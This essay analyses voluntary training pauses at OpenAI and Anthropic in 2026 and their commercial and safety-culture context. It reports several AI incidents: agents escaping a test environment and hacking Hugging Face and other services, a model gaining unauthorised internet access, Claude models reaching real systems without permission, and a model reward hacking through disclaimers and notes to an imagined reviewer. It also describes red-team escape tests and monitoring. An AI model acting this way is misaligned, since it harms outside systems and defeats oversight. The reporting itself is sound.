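OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, although no law required them to. Most of these pauses followed an incident in which a model did something dangerous that nobody had asked for, and they ended once engineers had improved the company's security and monitoring. No incident prompted the two measures Anthropic announced in November. One of them, a 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research, is the clearest case of a company choosing to develop AI more slowly.

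The table lists the pauses the two companies have described. The information in every row comes from the companies, and no outsider appears to have confirmed that the work stopped.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | An RL run, which went back to an earlier point | The run, with corrected tasks | Signs that the model was cheating | Three days of training lost |
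| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL tasks | Apparently, training on approved tasks | Faulty tasks arrived faster than staff could check them | About a month |
| OpenAI, July | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Work on better tests | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Unclear |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on models intended for release | Other training | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
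| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Work that met the rules | Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Varied by task |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | The attack and Astra's test results | Longer than the two-week pause |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL tasks and some hacking tests | Other RL | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
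| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal use of its frontier models | Security testing | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research runs, safety and security work | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | Safety and security research with that model | No incident, but concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model |

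Other developers may have paused training too, since a company can stop a run without telling anyone. The table omits Meta's delay to its Muse agent because it held up a release rather than training. The table also leaves out delays that the US government imposed. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

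### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model it had trained to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's usual pre-release tests had not caught these failures, so it used the failures to design new tests.

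The larger pauses began after OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment that month and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

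OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It considered frontier RL one of its riskiest activities because a very capable model gets access to tools, and sometimes to sensitive systems and networks. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the training.

Astra had no part in the attack, but its possible "Critical" rating gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure environments, which delayed capability research the longest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested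 this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

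In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting, as Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September. The median researcher was by then using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A count of experiments doesn't show how large or useful they were, and some may have been safety work. Still, it is very unlikely that OpenAI's research as a whole lost close to two weeks. Holding back a very large run may even have freed chips for smaller experiments.

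### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that RL and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after they were paused, so the pause began on 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* dates the pause less precisely, to the end of September. It also mentions reports that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. Those reports may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company gave the internet access as its reason.

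This pause was broader than the one in August because it covered evaluation and internal use as well as training. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments, and they found several ways out. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved the systems that monitor and shut down runs. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on, so finding it also helped people outside OpenAI.

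The September findings suggest that the August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI had restarted its largest run because its new requirements were in place, but had to stop again 23 days later. OpenAI said its agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. That is reassuring about the monitoring, but much less so about the isolation that the August pause was meant to strengthen.

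OpenAI described these tests and repairs on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

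### Anthropic's faulty training tasks

Anthropic interrupted training twice before the summer, both times because of flaws in its RL tasks. If a model can score well on a flawed task without solving it, training will teach it to cheat.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model, changed the tasks and resumed training.

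By April the problem had grown. Anthropic was producing tasks faster than its staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. The company stopped all changes to its production RL tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after fixing them.

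Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that a pause to fix training tasks can make a model safer. The same fixes probably also make it more useful, since customers don't want a model that fakes its results. A company with no interest in slowing down would therefore still have reason to make them.

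On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In response, Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks.

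Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the time it disclosed the pauses on 31 August, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review or a better version of the monitoring program.

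### A January start and a 14-day wait

Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January without any such emergency. According to Mathur, Amodei denied that an incident, or even a credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Mynavi News (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is still inadequate in January.

The wider programme includes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and a review of the training data and RL tasks. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before it adopts a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model. That assessment could slow capability work well beyond January if it leads Anthropic to reject a method that works.

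Smaller research runs are exempt from the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods and may start in January with a better design than it had in November.

The 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the two weeks begin when training ends. The wait gives people time to study the model before using it to help build its successor. Safety and security research is exempt only if Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei calls the rule experimental. He has also proposed that legislation require a 60–90 day wait, which he wants a government agency to be able to extend.

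Researchers lose more capability work during the wait if the new model is a bigger improvement on the one they already have. If it would make them 10% faster, they lose about 1.3 days of progress over a 14-day wait. If it would make them 50% faster, they lose about 4.7 days. Under a 60–90 day wait, they would lose about 5–8 days with the 10% speedup and 20–30 days with the 50% speedup. These losses add up over several generations of models. This helps to explain why Eli Lifland's estimate of the loss from the 14-day rule, about two weeks by the time AI research is fully automated, is larger than the loss from any one 14-day wait.

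### Staff and computing power

Anthropic moved staff to security work several months before its summer incidents. Starting in April, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and by early summer most had done so.

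Most of the work given up in April was probably on products rather than model capabilities, because product engineers build the applications around a model and don't usually train it. The autumn transfers should slow capability work more, because they took people mainly from the teams that train and run the models. The next group, of more than 100, includes some of Anthropic's senior technical leaders. It's impossible to say what share of its capability work Anthropic is giving up without knowing how many people remain on those teams. The transfers will also slow that work more if people stay on security instead of returning in January, since a researcher who goes back after six weeks has only delayed some of it.

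Brockman said OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Its engineers then used AI models to help secure the company's systems.

OpenAI's figure of 20% extra computing for monitoring applies only to inference, the computing a model uses to produce its output. If generating attempts at tasks takes half of an RL run's computing, monitoring adds about 10% to the whole run. The monitoring now covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

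This overhead comes from training more safely, not from moving chips from capability research to safety research. It might still slow OpenAI for longer than its pauses did, because a 10% overhead would add two weeks to a 20-week run, as long as the whole August pause, and the delay would recur with every later run. OpenAI could avoid the delay by spending money on more chips.

### Who decided when to resume

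Before the Astra pause, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already set out part of the condition for it by requiring safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders could therefore learn from the framework that OpenAI should hold back, but not how to tell when it was ready to continue.

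The large RL run was already on hold when OpenAI said it would require tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It later published some results for Astra. In a test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of test runs, while Astra never did. That difference is encouraging, but the large run was meant to produce a more capable version of Astra, which might behave differently. OpenAI also chose the test and decided what counted as passing.

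Anthropic set exit criteria for its reassigned teams in April and required approval for each repaired RL task. Both rules made it harder for an impatient manager to declare the work finished, though Anthropic itself judged whether its teams had met them. Anthropic aims to start the postponed pretraining run in January but has not promised to. This is sensible, because a fixed end date for the pause would let the run go ahead whether or not the safeguards were ready. The plan would be more convincing if Anthropic published the standard that the run has to meet.

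The 14-day rule is easier to check because it has a fixed length. An evaluator would need to know when training ended and what people used the model for during the next two weeks. The exemption for safety research makes that use harder to check, and critics already complain that outsiders cannot audit Anthropic's claims.

Outside checks became somewhat more likely on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors will first examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and some will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

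Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That could make a pause harder to check, since employees may be the first to know that a team has kept working. In any case, the agreements came more than six weeks after OpenAI's September pause ended.

### How long the pauses were

OpenAI's two main RL pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. Even if all its progress had stopped on those days, a modest acceleration would make up for the lost time. A company that works 25% faster than the year before and loses 25 days still gets about 16% more done. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic had accelerated by about 100%. OpenAI may have sped up less, but its pauses were only partial.

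Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because he is comparing it with a company's lead. If Anthropic leads by three months, postponing its next big model by six weeks puts about half of that lead at risk. Lifland estimates that the same delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days. The two views are compatible, because the date on which AI becomes dangerous depends on all the research that continues as well as on one company's next model.

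OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It probably lost research time, since it stopped several kinds of work and had to rebuild the systems for other kinds. But it released Astra only days after restarting its largest run, so any delay to that product was short.

### Repairing security or slowing down

Anthropic defines pacing within a company as decisions "that prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly argues that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. By these definitions, every pause in the table counts as pacing.

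The definitions are useful for judging whether a company is careful. They are less useful for predicting whether it will give up capability, because a company can be in a great hurry and still stop to repair a broken security system. Once the repair is finished, that company returns to its previous speed, whereas a company that wants to slow down holds back work it could already do securely.

By this test, OpenAI's two RL pauses and Anthropic's summer pause were mainly repairs. They were voluntary and reduced a real danger to other people, but each company also had a strong interest in keeping its agents from attacking anyone else. The hold on OpenAI's largest run went somewhat further. OpenAI wanted better evidence about how its models behaved, as well as stronger isolation, and said it had slowed the pace of scaling. It still resumed the run within ten days of announcing the hold.

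Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is a mixed case. Much of the extra time goes to protecting the model from theft, which is a repair, but Anthropic chose to raise its standard without an incident forcing it to. If Anthropic postpones the run again in January while rivals press ahead, that will be better evidence that it is willing to slow down. The 14-day wait best fits the description of a slowdown because it applies even when Anthropic has found nothing wrong with the model and already considers it safe enough for other research.

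OpenAI writes a safety case before some frontier RL runs, which could also slow it permanently. In Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, Altman says development should be slower than it could be, because safety cases, evaluations and monitoring take time and resources, though he still expects rapid progress. How much safety cases slow OpenAI will depend on whether it ever rejects one as inadequate.

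Pauses for repair may also become shorter. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and in September its agents helped to find flaws, fix them and restart training in less than two weeks. If AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up research, the companies could respond to each new incident and lose little time. By contrast, a fixed two-week wait without the best model sets research back more as that model becomes more useful to researchers.

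## What restraint costs a company when rivals keep going

A company that delays its next model can keep selling the current one, so the delay costs little until a rival offers something better. A company that is further ahead has more time before that happens, and it then loses less if its customers can't easily switch.

### How long a lead lasts

On Amodei's estimate, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he thinks they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company falls a full six weeks behind schedule while its rivals keep their pace, it loses this much of its lead:

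| Lead before the delay | Share lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% |
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 12% |

These are upper limits for Anthropic's delay, because its smaller research runs will recover some of the time.

AI companies used to hold their leads for longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no competitor clearly overtook it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a year later. More recently, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

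The autumn of 2026 shows how short a lead can be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged it clearly the best model available for the time being. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents. If both judgements are right, Anthropic led on coding for about eight weeks. Releasing Opus 5.5 six weeks later would have cut that lead to about two weeks.

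A company that loses first place on a benchmark may still keep its customers for a while. In its analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, PitchBook gives benchmark leads a half-life of 6–12 months but expects switching costs to last longer. Large companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test software and comply with regulations, so replacing it would take more than choosing another model.

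Other users switch models faster. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Apparently, cheap models had taken over much of the simple work while customers kept paying Anthropic for the difficult work. Customers would notice most on the difficult work if Anthropic's models fell behind.

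### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has more to fear from falling behind than Google or Meta does, because it has no advertising business to support it. In its October 2026 prospectus, it said that "substantially all" of its revenue came from AI. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. This shows how quickly customers move to newer models, but many of them switch from one Claude model to the next, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its sales by skipping a release.

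NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company's prospectus warned that training pauses could delay revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. As a rough illustration, if its next model would raise that by 20%, or about $3.4 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion. That is little more than 1% of the almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its stock-market listing on 19 November raised a further $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

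A long slowdown would be much harder to afford. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of its sales. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most customers pay by usage while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. Anthropic signed these contracts expecting fast growth, and they now give it a strong reason to avoid slowing down.

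The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus show that the company considers a competitive penalty possible, but not how large it expects the penalty to be. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Zvi finds another part of the prospectus more revealing. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace frontier development only if the whole industry did. It also described using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and said it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. His reading is slightly too harsh on the first point, because Anthropic also disclosed there a training delay it had undertaken alone. The second point matters more for the future, because Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts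 work that it told investors it needed to compete.

Shareholders who dislike such rules have little power to remove them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A single special share also gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips.

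### The bill for Mythos and for OpenAI's pauses

In an October X post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The timing makes this plausible. An open Chinese model took eight months to nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale for about half of that time.

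The loss from restraint is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue. Sales grew by 145% in the second quarter, although Anthropic withheld its best model from most customers for ten of the thirteen weeks. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, when a version of that model was on general sale most of the time. Zvi blames the slowdown on several things, including users' dislike of some Opus models, problems with how Fable handled customer data and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

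Anthropic might have grown even faster in the spring if it had sold Mythos, but it was short of chips and could not have served everyone who wanted the model. A company that already has more customers than it can serve gives up less by withholding a model, so the cost to Anthropic of withholding Mythos is probably a poor guide to what a company with spare chips would lose by doing the same.

OpenAI has given no figure for the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. Its earlier pauses fell in the third quarter, when, according to Zvi, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic had also paused some training. In any case, a quarter's sales depend mostly on models finished before it began, so the competitive harm from a training pause should appear later, if the next model arrives late or is worse than a rival's.

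### Why one day's share price says little

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7% and concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost. CNBC put it at 5%, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which adds that the first week of trading had been volatile.

There are several reasons to be careful with this:

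- The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, as Tech Trenches acknowledges.
- Investors already knew about the delay in outline. Anthropic had disclosed it in October, before its shares were trading, so there was no price to react at the time.
- The essay contained other commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where possible, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
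- OpenAI called for industry-wide limits the same day. An investor who expected rivals to slow down too had less reason to worry about Anthropic.

The price suggests that investors didn't see the announcement as a disaster. It can't show whether they thought the delay would cost the company nothing or would cost it little compared with the effect of everything else they learned that day.

### Google's autumn

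Google's model announcements while its rivals were pausing are the closest thing to a test of the penalty for restraint. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Neon seven weeks later, with Carbon and Hydrogen in between. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu says the model offers frontier-level performance on complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

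Google was speeding up by the same means that Anthropic had chosen to restrict. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google was moving faster because its AI systems had become better at helping to develop their successors, though he said human oversight would remain essential. Mint (2026) summarises the interview, which appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, also of Google, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

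Neon reportedly has more daily users than any other model on Google's coding platform, Antigravity, and in its Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu said people had been willing to switch platforms for something that worked better. But he gave no user numbers or market share, and a model's popularity within Google's own products doesn't show that customers left Anthropic or OpenAI. Neon's first-place ranking comes from Google's account of a single index. Zvi had thought Argon was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5.

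Rivals' restraint can explain very little of Google's success that autumn. Kavukcuoglu was already saying in September that Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, so Google must have begun the work before most of the pauses. Google was also catching up after falling behind, and it had a new head of its AI laboratory from August. Its parent company planned to invest about $205 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Any of these could explain a burst of releases.

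Anthropic's pretraining delay cannot explain Google's releases. The run was due to start in November, so its model could hardly have competed with Neon even without the delay. The delay will matter commercially in 2027, when the evidence will be whether Anthropic's customers leave in the weeks before the postponed model arrives and whether they return afterwards.

What Google did in the autumn shows that a leading company can't count on its rivals to slow down because it has. In the interview, as Mint reports it, Kavukcuoglu said nothing to suggest that Google planned to match Anthropic's delay.

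### How Google reacted to ChatGPT

Google was once more cautious than OpenAI about releasing chatbots. It had a capable one, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but gave the public only limited access to it. In December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation.

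Google became less cautious after ChatGPT proved popular. The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and that the company then planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had found it unreliable and that one had pleaded with colleagues not to launch it.

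By holding back LaMDA, Google lost the chance to define a new kind of product. Its most visible loss came after it began to hurry. Two days after Google announced Bard, people noticed that an advertisement showed it making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors' fear of Microsoft, which had just added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, probably caused some of that fall.

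Google's recovery by 2026 suggests that a company can start late and still catch up. But Google had search advertising to pay for the years this took, and a company that earns nearly all its money from AI might not have survived that long.

### Rival releases and shorter testing

A company can also respond to competition by testing its models less. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date in May. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's schedule can lead a company to shorten testing, although it rests on what insiders told journalists.

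In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. Some testers got less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason through problems. METR, which evaluated o3 before its release, wrote that it had relatively little time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing periods. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

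Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, but they are best at finding dangers somebody has already thought of. A person exploring the model may need time to find a new danger.

Nobody appears to have systematically studied whether AI companies across the industry shorten testing in response to rivals' releases. A study would need the dates when testers got access to each model, which companies seldom publish. It would also have to separate the effect of competition from that of better tools, which could also shorten testing. One way is to compare models that the same company tested in the same year, some just before a rival's expected launch and some when no launch was expected. Embedded evaluators could record the access dates without revealing anything about how a model works.

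### Whether caution pays for itself

Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone has to weigh the commercial cost against what its caution might earn.

Customers may pay more for a model they trust. Anthropic's strong position with large companies is consistent with this, since such companies have more to lose from a model that leaks data or deletes files. But they may also choose Claude because it writes good code. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though it was as publicly committed to safety as before, which suggests that a reputation for caution does not make up for models that customers like less. Caution is most likely to attract customers when it makes the product more reliable. They benefit less from stronger protection against theft of the weights,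 and all they notice is the delay to the next model.

Restraint may also help a company recruit, if Amodei is right that responsible practices attract candidates. Zvi doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is always their real reason for joining, since a candidate who knows that Anthropic hires for cultural fit has an incentive to praise its practices anyway. Still, if caution attracts even a few people with rare skills, they could make up some of the time lost to a delay. Nobody has published figures showing how often this happens.

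Avoiding a serious incident could be worth far more than either. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic was expected to be valued at roughly $1.5 trillion. If an incident would wipe out a tenth of that, or $150 billion, a delay that costs $1.6 billion would recover its cost by making the incident about one percentage point less likely. The 10% is only an assumption, but at this valuation even a small reduction in risk can justify waiting several weeks on financial grounds alone.

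However careful a company is, an incident involving a rival's model can still harm it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business (KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026)). If Anthropic prevents an incident by slowing down, its competitors benefit without having to slow down themselves, and they can use the time to win its customers.

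## Safety culture and the influence of staff

AI companies have reason to fear losing the people who build their models, because few people know how to manage a very large training run. Researchers who wanted to slow capability work might therefore be able to make their employer do it. But many of them would have to want this, and surveys suggest that AI researchers as a whole are divided.

### What researchers want

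AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The survey asked some of them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". Of the 675 who answered, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

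The most recent survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents chose slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

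Respondents were asked to assume that any change in pace would apply to all projects, which removes the main objection to slowing down, that a project would fall behind its rivals. Even so, only about a third preferred slower progress, while 72% wanted more AI safety research. Many researchers apparently take the danger seriously but would rather add safety work than hold back capability work.

These respondents are a poor guide to opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of 2026.

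A newer survey found more support for slowing down, but it is much weaker evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech.ro, 2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026 and that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even with a random sample, a survey of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

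Evidence about the views of staff at the leading companies comes mostly from what some of them choose to say in public. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Such statements cannot show how common these views are, because colleagues who disagree have less reason to speak up.

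### What safety culture requires

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organisation report hazards and whether its leaders act on them. The term spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when nuclear experts concluded that good equipment and written rules were not enough. Accidents and research in other dangerous fields suggest three tests for an AI company.

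One part of safety culture is whether people can report problems without punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The psychologist James Reason called the principle behind this a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but know which conduct is unacceptable.

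A company that discloses many lapses may be safer than one that discloses none. In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded more errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit them.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop any job they thought unsafe, but they didn't use it in April 2010 because nobody recognised the danger in time. They misread a pressure test and carried on, and the explosion that followed killed eleven people.

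One test of a safety culture is whether leaders accept delay. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. The managers had heard the warning, but they wanted proof that the launch was dangerous when they should have wanted proof that it was safe.

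### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so it had as much formal power to halt development as anyone in the industry, but Altman was back within five days.

OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back after the board dismissed him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. The signers threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman days earlier.

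The staff revolt that returned Altman to OpenAI is the clearest evidence that employees who act together can overrule the people formally in charge. They used that power to keep the company on its existing course, but they were not voting on whether to slow down. The board had not accused Altman of moving too fast, and his temporary replacement said the board did not remove him over any specific disagreement about safety. Many employees also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of staff shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving.

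Transformer notes that four people known for their safety concerns, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, apparently did not sign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that the investigation had given employees no way to share information confidentially. That was a serious flaw by the first test of a safety culture.

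### The departures of 2024

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

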